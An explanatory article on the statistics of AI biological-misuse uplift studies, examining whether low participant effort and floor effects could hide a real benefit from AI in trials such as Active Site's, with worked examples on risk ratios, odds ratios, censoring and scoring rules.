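# Low participant effort and floor effects in studies of AI assistance for biological misuse

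## What misuse uplift studies measure and what the low-effort objection claims

A misuse uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on tasks related to causing harm. This improvement is called uplift. The studies usually compare an AI-assisted group, which has AI models and the internet, with an internet-only group. In biology, the worry is that a chatbot could coach someone through making a biological weapon, and the tasks are safe substitutes for parts of that work.

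Several of the best-known studies found no statistically significant difference between the groups. They include attack-planning exercises that the research institute RAND and the AI company OpenAI published in 2024, and a large laboratory trial that the research group Active Site ran in 2025. The low-effort objection is a reason to distrust such results. If participants in both groups do not try very hard, both score near the bottom of the scale, and a real benefit from AI goes undetected.

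### Why researchers run these studies

The easiest way to test a model for dangerous knowledge is to ask it questions. While models scored below biologists on such tests, companies could use the scores to help rule out risk. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, says this period ended in early 2025, when OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. However, a high score does not show whether a beginner with the model can do laboratory work they could not do before, because the beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer.

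Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful material, end as soon as that material appears. The exercises rarely include a comparison with what motivated people could manage through ordinary web search, and without one nobody can tell how much the model added. Some companies' safety policies already depend on that comparison. OpenAI, for example, has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with biological threats, meaning help beyond what they could get without the model.

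Uplift studies supply the missing comparison between people with AI assistance and people without it, so their results carry unusual weight. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks uplift studies on biological tasks as the strongest possible evidence about AI-enabled biological risk.

### Groups, tasks and scores

Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI, so that talent, training and diligence are spread about evenly between the groups. Low effort therefore does not favour either group, and researchers can attribute a sizeable gap in the results to the AI. People who raise the low-effort objection accept this but argue that both groups score too low for the comparison to be informative.

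The meaning of "the internet alone" varies from study to study. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the Active Site trial, in which the internet-only group could use search engines, YouTube and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries that search engines now show. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition in which the AI does the task by itself, to separate what the model can do from what people get out of it.

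The tasks fall into three broad types. In planning studies, participants play the attacker and write all or part of a plan, and experts grade it on a scale for qualities such as accuracy, completeness or the chance it would work. The RAND and OpenAI studies took this form, as did several evaluations that the AI company Anthropic publishes with its models. Vaccaro and colleagues divide the AI-assisted group's score by the internet-only group's and get 0.94 for the RAND study, 1.15 for OpenAI's and 2.5 for Anthropic's test of its model Claude Opus 4.

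Other studies set questions with known answers and count how many each person gets right. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did this with eight sets of biosecurity-related questions and problems, and found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the participants were not using all the help available. Participants who made little effort would produce that pattern, but so would participants who tried hard and did not know how to prompt a model well.

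Laboratory studies are the rarest. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a small pilot, separates "real uplift", meaning better execution in the lab, from uplift in knowledge. The Active Site trial is much larger, with 153 novices who spent eight weeks on basic techniques that together model the steps of building a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Assessors scored each task pass or fail, with an easier intermediate milestone, and did not know which group a sample came from. Participants knew their own group, which is unavoidable when the treatment is a chatbot.

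Sizes differ as much as tasks do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists studies that range from a laboratory test by Anthropic with 8 participants to its own trial with 527 red teams. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

### The statistical terms

One result from the Active Site trial illustrates most of the vocabulary. In the internet-only group, 5 of 76 people completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 4 of 77 in the AI-assisted group.

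- Uplift can be a difference or a ratio. A rise in the success rate from 10% to 20% is an uplift of 10 percentage points, or a doubling.
- The base rate is the share of the internet-only group that succeeds. Here it is 5 in 76, or 6.6%.
- The risk ratio is the success rate of the AI-assisted group divided by that of the internet-only group. Here 5.2% divided by 6.6% gives 0.79. A value of 1 means no difference. The word "risk" comes from medicine and has nothing to do with danger in this context.
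- The odds ratio makes the same comparison with odds, which are successes divided by failures. Here 4/73 divided by 5/71 gives 0.78.
- The confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at a stated level, usually 95%. For this risk ratio it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with an AI that cut the success rate to a quarter and with one that multiplied it by two and a half.
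- A null result is a comparison that finds no statistically significant difference. The p-value here was 0.759: if AI had no effect at all, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.
- Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if that effect is real. Hong and colleagues put theirs at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2, which at this base rate means a rise from 6.6% to roughly 12%. The trial would miss such a rise nearly two times in three.
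- A floor effect is a loss of information when many scores sit at or near the lowest value the measure can record. If a task has ten steps and only the finished product counts, a person who stalls at step two and a person who stalls at step nine both score zero.

The risk ratio and the odds ratio are close in this example because success was rare, but they differ more when success is common. On the trial's cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI-assisted group and 55.3% of the internet-only group succeeded, which gives a risk ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8. A reader who confuses the two will misjudge the size of the effect.

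Ratios also work poorly when the base rate is close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues, who want the ratio to be the field's main measure, note that it becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without AI, and they propose treating that case as a separate warning flag. If the base rate is just above zero, the ratio is finite, but one or two more successes can change it a lot. If 3 people in the internet-only group had completed the Active Site sequence instead of 5, the risk ratio would have been 1.32 instead of 0.79.

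The definition of a null result causes the most trouble in practice because readers easily mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference". Vaccaro and colleagues ask researchers to follow a null result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data confine the effect to a range that the researchers decided in advance was too small to matter. An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 would fail most such tests. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 4.16 has an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, which lies wholly above 1, so their result is not null.

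### The objection as five claims

Spelled out, the low-effort objection is a chain:

1. Participants make less effort than a determined attacker would.
2. Low effort lowers scores in both groups.
3. Low scores compress the difference between the groups.
4. Small samples then miss the compressed difference.
5. So a null result does not show that AI adds no risk.

Each claim can be false independently. The first is about how particular people behaved, and hired participants sometimes work hard. Those in the Active Site trial attended an average of 37 of 39 four-hour sessions. Attendance is a weak measure of effort, but these participants had not dropped out.

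Claim 2 is false if the scores depend on something that effort cannot supply. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues reexamined the Active Site transcripts and found that the AI models frequently gave incorrect advice. A participant who follows incorrect advice diligently will still fail. The claim can also be partly true. If participants lose motivation when they learn that they will not get the AI, effort falls mainly in the internet-only group, and the study will overstate uplift.

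Whether claim 3 holds depends on the measure. Suppose low effort halves both success rates, from 20% and 10% to 10% and 5%. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 5, but the risk ratio stays at 2. Claim 4 depends on how large the effect is to begin with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports in its comparison that Zhang and colleagues found their fourfold gain with only 57 novices.

A reader can reject the objection's claims about effort and still accept its conclusion, claim 5, because a study with a very wide confidence interval cannot show that AI adds no risk, whatever kept the scores low. Proof that participants did not try would weaken the null result as evidence of safety, but it would not be evidence that AI would have helped them if they had.

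### Who makes the objection

Soon after the Active Site results appeared in 2026, one critic of the trial argued that hourly pay, though normal in research, does not attract people with the drive of someone who wants to kill on a vast scale. The critic said that a study meant to find the most that novices can achieve with AI should therefore offer a substantial bonus for completing the tasks and bring participants' motivation as close to an attacker's as an ethics board will allow.

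Hong and colleagues report that participants in the trial received "a bonus upon completion of the protocol" in addition to hourly pay. This could mean a bonus for succeeding at the tasks or for staying until the last day. Only a bonus for success would give a participant who is stuck a reason to keep trying.

People who run uplift studies have raised a broader version of this worry. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (RCTs are randomised controlled trials), Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies in several fields, with a median sample of 110 people, and 7 of the studies aimed in some way at worst-case misuse. Recruitment came up as a central limit on how far the results generalise. Researchers can't recruit real adversaries, so they use students, professionals or subject experts, whose "motivations, incentives,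 and constraints differ systematically" from those of real adversaries. The accuracy of a study's uplift estimate therefore depends on how closely its incentives and task framing reproduce the behaviour that matters.

This is good support for claim 1, and it comes from people with no obvious wish to disparage their own method. Two of the paper's authors also worked on the Active Site trial. It does not support the whole chain, because the finding on recruitment concerns whom the results apply to, not whether weak motivation pushed scores to the floor in any particular study. Paskov and colleagues also acknowledge limits in the sample, since most interviewees worked in the United States and only one came from an AI company.

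### Trying harder and being someone else

People who raise the low-effort objection often treat two claims as one: that the same participants would do better if they tried harder, and that attackers are different people from the participants. The first claim is about effort and the second is about recruitment, so pay that fails to attract motivated people is a recruitment problem, while a completion bonus mostly changes how hard people work after they enroll.

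Researchers could test the low-effort objection by recruiting one pool of people, paying some a flat rate and others by results, and checking whether performance pay raises scores and widens the gap between the AI-assisted and internet-only groups. Paskov and colleagues note that performance pay also gives the internet-only group a reason to cheat by secretly using AI, which would shrink the measured uplift.

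Paying participants more does much less to address the objection that attackers differ from them. An attacker may have scientific training, years to spend, accomplices, or long practice with AI models. One of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used generative AI will probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning the tools. METR makes a related point about the Active Site trial, which measured the models' capability combined with the participants' ability to use it, and neither remark implies that participants made little effort.

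Some of the gap comes from the study's rules, which would have limited even a participant as determined as any attacker. Active Site participants could not study the subject at home or message anyone for help, and they had at most 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

The two complaints also lead to different predictions. If participants made too little effort, stronger incentives should raise both groups' scores above the floor and reveal any benefit from AI. If the problem is who takes part, testing trained biologists could show either more or less uplift than testing novices. Biologists would start from a higher base rate, which removes the floor effect, and they are better able to spot a model's mistakes, but they also need less help.

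## How low effort produces low scores in both groups

The effect of low effort on an uplift study depends on what the participants leave undone. Participants who go home early or give up after the first failure will probably score badly with or without AI, while those who paste in a chatbot's answer without reading it may score well.

### What effort consists of

Effort in these studies has at least four parts: time, persistence after failure, checking, and the work of questioning the AI.

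Extra hours raise a score only if the participant can use them to make progress. Zhang and colleagues gave participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and collected their best-guess answers at regular intervals. The AI-assisted group's scores rose over time on most sets of questions, while the internet-only group's scores barely changed. If another hour of searching adds almost nothing to a score, short working hours would not explain the internet-only group's low scores. However, that group's scores may also have stayed flat because participants had stopped trying.

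Persistence matters most where people can try again, and the Active Site trial allowed unlimited attempts at each laboratory task. Suppose each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success. A person who stops after one attempt succeeds 20% of the time, and a person who makes four attempts succeeds 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from a failure or repeat the mistake, but the gap is large enough that giving up early could account for many low scores. Many participants in the trial did keep trying after they failed. Internet-only participants needed a median of 8 attempts to pass the basic pipetting test, and AI-assisted participants needed 5.

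Checking has a similar effect when a task is all-or-nothing. Many of Zhang and colleagues' questions asked for every correct statement in a list, and one misjudged statement made the whole answer wrong. With five statements, a careful person who judges each one correctly 90% of the time gets the whole question right 59% of the time, while a careless person who judges each one correctly 70% of the time gets it right only 17% of the time. The same calculation applies to a laboratory procedure with five steps that must all work.

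The last part, questioning the AI well, applies only to the AI-assisted group. Hong and colleagues found that total use of the AI models in the Active Site trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that AI models process) per person. About 40% of the AI-assisted group never uploaded an image, although this count leaves out images sent to Anthropic's model Claude. Participants can fail to upload images out of ignorance as well as laziness. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, cites practitioners who said that participants may not realise they can send a chatbot photographs of their experiments. Ignorance is a less likely explanation in the Active Site trial, where everyone had four hours of training that covered image tools.

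Three simple models describe how low effort could change measured uplift. They predict distortions of different sizes, and one predicts a distortion in the opposite direction from the other two.

### Dilution

Suppose that a share *s* of the participants in each group makes no real attempt. They score the same with AI as without it, because they do not use what they have. Everyone else gains an amount *G* from AI. The average gain that the study records is then:

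observed gain = (1 − *s*) × *G*

If 30% of participants in each group make no attempt and AI raises the success rate of the rest by 20 percentage points, the measured difference between the groups is 0.7 × 20 = 14 points. For example, if AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40% among people who try, the internet-only group scores 14% overall and the AI-assisted group scores 28%.

The gain shrinks in proportion to the share of participants who do nothing, so moderate disengagement reduces it only moderately. A 20-point gain would shrink to 5 points only if three-quarters of the participants did nothing. Dilution cannot turn a gain into a loss as long as *s* is the same in both groups, but a study needs a larger sample to detect a 14-point gain than a 20-point one.

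The risk ratio stays at 2 in this example because people who make no attempt score zero. On multiple-choice questions, they can score above zero by guessing, which lowers the ratio. If 30% of each group guess and get 25% right, and AI raises everyone else's score from 40% to 60%, the group averages are 35.5% and 49.5%, and the ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.4.

The two groups may no longer have the same *s* once participants learn which group they are in. Suppose again that, among people who try, 20% succeed with the internet alone and 40% succeed with AI. If half of the internet-only group and 30% of the AI-assisted group give up, the recorded gain is 18 percentage points. If those shares are swapped, the gain is 6 points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) says that uneven compliance with instructions about AI use can prevent researchers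 from attributing a difference to AI, and recommends that they monitor compliance.

A member of the AI-assisted group who works hard but never opens the chatbot also causes dilution, because that person gains nothing from the AI and counts the same in the formula as someone who did not try. Several of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that AI-assisted participants often use the AI less than researchers expect.

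The Active Site trial allows a rough check of the formula. Of the 153 participants, 128 met the attendance standard, which for most purposes meant at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among these regular attenders, AI-assisted participants led by 17.2 points on the cell-growing task. The other 25 people made up 16% of the sample, so the formula predicts a lead of 0.84 × 17.2, or about 14.4 points, in the full sample. The actual lead was 13.6 points. The counts reported by Hong and colleagues also imply that AI made no visible difference to the people who fell short on attendance, since 2 of 13 succeeded with AI and 2 of 12 without it.

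Poor attendance does not explain the trial's main result. On the core sequence of three tasks, the AI-assisted group was 1.4 points behind in the full sample and 1.6 points behind among regular attenders, so excluding people who missed sessions did not reveal a benefit from AI. People who attended but did little work could still have diluted any effect.

### Effort and AI as complements

Two inputs are complements when more of one makes the other more useful. AI and effort are complements if the AI's advice helps only people who carry out the suggested step, describe what went wrong, ask again, and notice when an answer makes no sense. A participant who makes little effort takes the first plausible answer and stops there, and may do no better than someone with a search engine.

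When every participant makes only half an effort, the benefit of AI assistance itself is lost, so a better scale would not recover it. Under dilution, some participants do try, and an analyst who could identify them would see the full gain in their scores. Here, researchers would have to get participants to work harder. Otherwise, the study would correctly measure what AI does for unmotivated people but underestimate what it does for a determined attacker.

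Some of Zhang and colleagues' results fit this model. Additional time improved scores mainly for people who had AI, as one would expect if people get more out of AI by continuing to work with it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, novices with AI scored 0.278 on average, compared with 0.211 for the best AI model working alone. The participants must have added something, whether by comparing several models' answers or by writing better prompts than the standard test prompt.

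The laboratory evidence is weaker. Hong and colleagues tested whether heavier AI users were more likely to succeed at growing cells. An increase of one standard deviation in tokens per session was associated with an odds ratio of 1.39, but the confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73. They take this as evidence against a simple relationship between more AI use and more success. However, the interval is also consistent with a large benefit from heavy use, and nobody assigned participants to use the AI more or less. People who were struggling may have asked the most questions, which would hide a real benefit.

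### Effort and AI as substitutes

An unmotivated person in the AI-assisted group can copy the chatbot's answer, while one in the internet-only group can copy an answer only if it is already on a web page. Low effort then lowers the internet-only group's scores more than the AI-assisted group's, and the study overstates uplift for people who are motivated to work hard.

Participants can easily copy AI output into written tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that 80.5% of AI-assisted novices got direct answers to key questions from the AI, and that their responses often seemed to contain text written by the models. Copying would often have raised their scores. On a set of molecular biology questions, AI models working alone scored 0.492, compared with 0.253 for novices using AI. On LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills, the models scored 0.605 and the novices 0.422. Novices who deferred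 more to the AI tended to score higher.

Flat hourly pay does not guarantee a null result. Most of the people who did the written tasks in that study were staff paid by the hour with no performance bonus, the arrangement that critics of uplift studies associate with low effort. Across the whole study, AI still raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a clear difference even though the internet-only group scored close to the bottom of the scale.

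Bored people copying from a chatbot would produce a similar pattern, so the result does not prove that the participants worked hard. However, 83.1% of the AI-assisted novices tried to verify what the AI told them, so plain copying cannot be the whole explanation. But a single attempt at verification takes little effort, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how much harder the internet-only group could have worked.

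Copying is less useful in a laboratory, where somebody still has to handle the cells. Even there, AI can reduce the persistence a participant needs. In the Active Site trial, the AI-assisted group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average, and the median number of attempts needed was 3, compared with 4 in the other group. Needing fewer attempts helps a person who gives up after three failures more than a person who would have tried ten times.

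### Which model the objection needs

The made-up success rates below compare the three models. The first row shows what a study would record if every participant worked as hard as an attacker.

| Case | Internet-only group | AI-assisted group | Gain | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone makes a full effort | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2.0 |
| Dilution: 30% make no attempt | 14% | 28% | 14 points | 2.0 |
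| Complements: everyone makes half an effort | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 1.2 |
| Substitutes: everyone makes half an effort | 10% | 35% | 25 points | 3.5 |

The internet-only group scores 10% in both of the last two rows. A critic who knew only that this group was bored and did badly could not tell whether the study hid or exaggerated a benefit from AI.

Evidence of low effort is therefore not enough to support the low-effort objection. There must also be dilution, a floor effect, or complementarity between effort and AI. If effort and AI are substitutes, low effort would instead inflate uplift. A null result from unmotivated participants would then be better evidence that AI adds little, because AI made no detectable difference even under conditions that favoured it.

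Real studies probably mix all three, since some people do nothing, some copy, and some follow up half-heartedly. The objection looks more plausible for laboratory trials, where advice helps only if someone acts on it, than for written tests that a chatbot can complete. Planning exercises fall in between, because a chatbot can write a plan but a participant may have to press it for detail to earn a high mark from an expert grader.

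### How researchers detect disengagement

Survey researchers have studied this problem as careless responding, also called insufficient effort responding. *More than just noise* defines it as a failure to read or adequately process the questions, so that the answers do not reflect the person's real position. Researchers look for it in several ways, most of which need some adjustment for an uplift study.

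**Response times.** Researchers who study tests use the term "rapid guess" for an answer given faster than anyone could read the question. It is hard to choose a cut-off time, so *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* instead treats survey data as a mixture of attentive and careless answers and uses timing to help separate them. In an uplift study, a five-second answer to a hard virology question suggests a guess in the internet-only group, but in the AI-assisted group it could be a correct answer that the participant pasted in.

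**Attention checks** are questions with an obvious expected answer, such as whether the respondent agrees that all their friends are aliens. People who fail them are also more likely to rush, according to research cited in *Characterizing low effort responding among young African adults recruited via Facebook advertising*, so the checks have some validity. They also flag some attentive people. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* describes a respondent who thought seriously about the aliens question and replied that we are all aliens if there is life elsewhere. Too many checks can confuse attentive people or change how they experience the survey. An attention check would also reveal little about persistence in a laboratory, since a person can read every instruction and still give up after one failed experiment.

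Survey researchers detect low effort by looking for people who choose the same option throughout or contradict themselves. The nearest equivalent in written work is a very short or repetitive answer. But length is a poor measure of effort when one group has a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that AI access made the average response about 38 words longer and slightly less clear. A researcher who judged effort by word count would conclude, perhaps wrongly, that the AI-assisted group had tried harder.

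Researchers can ask participants how much effort they made. *Let's talk about pain catastrophizing measures* reports a study in which participants rated their attention from "almost no attention" to "my full attention" and said whether the researchers should use their data. Active Site used the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire. Average effort ratings were 5.7 in both groups in the first week, and in the last week they were 5.4 in the internet-only group and 5.1 in the AI-assisted group. This is some evidence against the idea that people without AI became discouraged and stopped trying. It is weaker evidence that everyone worked hard, because participants rated only the tasks they reported working on, not those they avoided.

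Computer logs can record searches, prompts, active time and attendance without relying on participants' honesty. Active Site's logs show an average of 23 prompts a day in the AI-assisted group, which makes widespread idleness unlikely. Some individuals could still have been idle, though, and the trial's formal standard for engagement was only one recorded search, prompt or training session during the whole study. Logs also measure the amount of activity rather than its quality, so a participant who sends 20 thoughtless prompts appears more active than one who sends 3 good ones.

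### How common disengagement is

Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues (2024), in *Careless responding detection revisited*, write that it is rare for every respondent to be attentive, especially when people have little motivation to take part. Respondents also become less careful as surveys get longer. No single rate of careless responding from surveys can be applied to uplift studies, because an anonymous questionnaire and eight weeks of laboratory work attract different people and give them different opportunities to disengage.

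Common pay schemes allow low effort. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with AI assistance, and roughly four in ten mentioned base pay but no bonus. *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests adding bonuses for reaching milestones. However, more money does not always increase effort. *Experimental methods*, Gneezy's review of the conventions of experimental economics, notes that small payments can weaken people's own interest in a task and that very large ones can make them perform worse under pressure.

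In the Active Site trial, 16% of participants fell short on attendance. If they were the only ones who did not try, they would dilute the average gain too little to hide a large effect. Low effort could hide a large effect only if many more participants came to the laboratory but did very little, or if AI's benefits depended strongly on effort.

Dropping disengaged participants from the analysis can introduce a new bias. Suppose the tasks are so frustrating without AI that the weaker members of the internet-only group quit, while similar people in the AI-assisted group carry on. Removing everyone who quit would leave the internet-only group with its strongest members and make AI look less useful than it is. The Active Site trial happened to keep 64 people in each group, which makes a large distortion less likely but does not rule it out. It is safer to measure diligence before assigning people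 to groups, for example with a tedious practice task, and then compare uplift between people who did well on it and people who did badly.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* ran volunteers through its test protocol and concludes that people differ too much in aptitude, disposition and motivation for formal hypothesis tests to make sense in uplift studies. It recommends that researchers instead aim for a rich description of how participants use AI. Close observation could help to tell the three models apart, because an observer can see whether a participant is idle, copying or following up. But it cannot replace the comparison between randomly assigned groups, because it does not show how participants would have done without AI.

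## How scores near zero shrink the measured difference

AI can help participants without changing their recorded scores if their progress still falls short of the lowest result that counts. A scale that also counts smaller amounts of progress can detect this benefit, but it can't recover the benefit that participants miss when they make too little effort to use the AI.

### The floor as a censored score

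Statisticians treat a floor effect as a form of censoring: the measure has a limit, and every value beyond the limit appears as the limit itself. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, define it this way. Each participant has a true or latent score, which in an uplift study reflects ability, effort and any help from AI. The latent score can fall below the lowest value that the test records. If that value is zero, then:

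observed score = max(0, latent score)

Suppose that latent scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. People below the floor add nothing to the group's average, so the mean observed score is the share of people above zero multiplied by their average score. The share above zero is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Their average score is μ + σφ(μ/σ)/Φ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the normal curve. Multiplying the two gives:

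mean observed score = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)

Suppose σ is 1 and AI raises everyone's latent score by 0.5. If the latent mean without AI is 1.0, the mean observed score is 1.0 × 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.08. With AI, the latent mean is 1.5 and the mean observed score is 1.53, so the measured gain is 0.45, close to the true 0.5. The same calculation with lower starting means gives much smaller gains.

| Latent mean without AI | Share above zero without AI | Mean observed score without AI | Mean observed score with AI | Observed gain |
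|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 84% | 1.08 | 1.53 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| −1.0 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| −1.5 | 7% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

In the last row, the measured difference is a tenth of the true gain. Only 7% of participants score above zero without AI and 16% with it. The rest get the same half-point of help but still score zero, so their gain isn't measured.

According to the low-effort objection, poor motivation moves both groups down this table. If better pay raised everyone in the last row by half a standard deviation, the observed gain would about double, to 0.11, but the study would still miss more than three-quarters of the true gain. When participants are far below the floor, making the test easier may reveal more of the true gain than increasing their effort would.

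The floor also reduces the spread of scores, which partly offsets the smaller gain because a small difference is easier to detect when scores vary little. For this reason, researchers often measure a gain in standard deviations. From the first row to the last, the raw gain falls to about an eighth of its former size, but the standardised gain falls only by about half, from 0.49 standard deviations to 0.25. Looking at the raw gain alone would therefore overstate how much harder the effect is to detect.

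Not every zero hides a lower latent score. Wang and Li distinguish floor effects from measures whose lowest value is genuine, such as the amount of alcohol that a non-drinker consumes. Uplift studies contain both kinds of zero. Two people who score zero on a written test may know very different amounts, but zero is the correct record of output for someone who tries to produce a harmless stand-in for a virus and ends up with nothing. Any progress the zero leaves out matters for a different question, namely whether more time or a better model would have let them finish.

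### When the outcome is pass or fail

A pass mark loses even more information, because it discards differences among people who pass as well as among those who fail. To see the effect on uplift, suppose AI always triples the odds of success. At a base rate of 5%, the odds are 5/95, or 0.053. Tripling them gives odds of 0.158, or a success rate of 0.158/1.158 = 13.6%.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Gain in percentage points | Risk ratio |
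|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| 40% | 66.7% | 26.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 | 1.1 |

If AI assistance triples the odds of success, the gain in percentage points is largest at a base rate of about 37% and shrinks towards both ends. Highly motivated participants could therefore cause a ceiling effect. If 90% of the internet-only group succeed, tripling the odds adds only 6.4 points, less than it adds at 5%. To detect uplift, organisers need a task of the right difficulty for the participants, and a large bonus could worsen that match as easily as improve it.

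Some researchers worry more about this ceiling than about the floor. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, since a study cannot find uplift if most people succeed without AI. Its pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had that problem. Within two attempts, 3 of 5 people with only the internet completed the task, compared with 4 of 5 who also had ChatGPT, although specialists helped participants who got stuck. Because 60% succeeded without AI, access to AI could have raised the success rate by at most 40 percentage points.

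A very hard task works well if AI helps enough to raise scores well above zero. If nobody succeeds without AI and a third of people succeed with it, the result is hard to dispute. But if the benefit is moderate, both groups stay near zero and the study cannot distinguish a helpful AI from a useless one. The pilot's recommendation to make tasks harder with time limits, missing materials or mislabelled samples would therefore suit a search for dramatic uplift, but would weaken a study meant to rule out moderate uplift.

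### Absolute and relative gains

In the table above, the absolute gain is smallest at a base rate of 1%, where the risk ratio is largest, so whether a floor "shrinks" uplift depends on which measure a study reports. Two tasks in the Active Site trial show how far the measures can diverge. The AI-assisted group's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher on the cell-growing task, but only 3.8 points higher (10.4% versus 6.6%) on a task that involved measuring RNA, a form of genetic material. The RNA task still showed the greater relative benefit, with a risk ratio of 1.58 compared with 1.25 for the cell-growing task. The odds ratios were similar, at about 1.6 for the RNA task and 1.8 for the cell-growing task.

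The larger ratio, 1.58 for the RNA task, was also much less certain than the 1.25 for the cell-growing task. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.57 to 4.43 for the RNA task and 0.97 to 1.62 for the cell-growing task. One more success in the internet-only group would have cut the RNA ratio to 1.32, but the cell-growing ratio only to 1.22.

A ratio of rates can also support opposite conclusions depending on whether the researcher counts successes or failures, as *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) explains. If AI triples the odds of success, it multiplies the success rate by 2.7 when the base rate is 5%, but only by 1.1 when the base rate is 90%. If the researcher counts failures instead, the effect looks larger at the 90% base rate, where AI cuts failures from 10% to 3.6%, nearly a threefold reduction. At the 5% base rate, it cuts them only from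 95% to 86%. The odds ratio and the difference in percentage points do not have this problem.

The choice between absolute gain, odds ratio and risk ratio matters most when a study's result is applied to attackers, whose success rate without AI may differ from the participants'. Suppose a study finds that AI raises success from 5% to 13.6%, and that attackers would succeed 40% of the time without it. If the absolute gain is the same for attackers, their success rate with AI would be 48.6%. If the odds ratio is the same, it would be about 67%. The risk ratio cannot be the same, because 2.7 times 40% is more than 100%.

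*On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* states the general rule.

At a base rate of 50%, a risk ratio cannot exceed 2 and a difference cannot exceed 50 percentage points, but the odds ratio has no upper limit (as noted in that 2022 paper).

This freedom makes the odds ratio convenient, but it does not show that AI multiplies the odds by the same amount for everyone. *Rejoinder to discussions on "Instrumental variable estimation of the causal hazard ratio"* (2022) makes this point against statisticians who expect differences in percentage points to vary more than odds ratios do. The constant odds ratio of 3 is also an assumption, so using it to argue that a floor hid a large benefit assumes part of the conclusion. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) collects conflicting opinions from medical research about which measure carries over best. One view is that perhaps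 none does, and that researchers should report how the effect varies with the base rate. An uplift study could do this by including tasks of several difficulties.

### Scoring rules that create floors

Some scoring rules push scores towards zero even when participants try hard. In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), for example, participants who missed a preliminary step got no points for more advanced steps in that category.

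Suppose a task has ten steps, each worth one point, and a participant has a 30% chance of getting each step right. The average score is 3 if every correct step counts, but 0.43 if marking stops at the first mistake. If AI raises the chance for each step to 40%, the average rises by 1 point under the first rule but by 0.24 under the second. For strong participants, the second rule enlarges the measured gain instead. If AI raises the chance from 80% to 90%, the average again rises by 1 point under the first rule, but by 2.3 under the second.

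Strict marking makes sense because a failure at a basic step would stop the real process. But someone who noticed the mistake could correct it and continue. Strict marking is therefore better suited to testing whether a first draft would work than to testing what its writer could eventually achieve.

Outcomes that require success at several tasks have a similar effect. Hong and colleagues planned the Active Site trial assuming that 53%, 58.5% and 42% of the internet-only group would succeed at the three core tasks. If the results were independent, only 13% would succeed at all three. They expected success at two of the tasks to be correlated, which raised their forecast for all three to 18.8%. That is less than half the 42% they assumed for the hardest task alone, and the drop doesn't come from low effort.

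The combined outcome can also show a smaller benefit than the individual tasks do. If AI raises success at each of three independent tasks from 30% to 40%, success at all three rises from 2.7% to 6.4%, a gain of 3.7 percentage points rather than 10. One very hard task can shrink the measured benefit further. If AI raises success from 30% to 60% on two tasks but leaves the third at 10%, success at all three rises only from 0.9% to 3.6%.

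If an attacker would also need every stage to work, success across all stages may be the most relevant outcome to measure. But a null result on that outcome cannot show whether AI was useless at every stage or useful at all but one, where a later model might overcome the obstacle.

### Recording partial progress

Partial credit is the obvious remedy. In a virology trial that Anthropic ran for its model Claude Mythos Preview, the average share of available credit ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 with an agentic version of the model, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's safety report. Participants assisted by the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, so a pass mark that required a flawless protocol would have hidden much of the difference between the groups.

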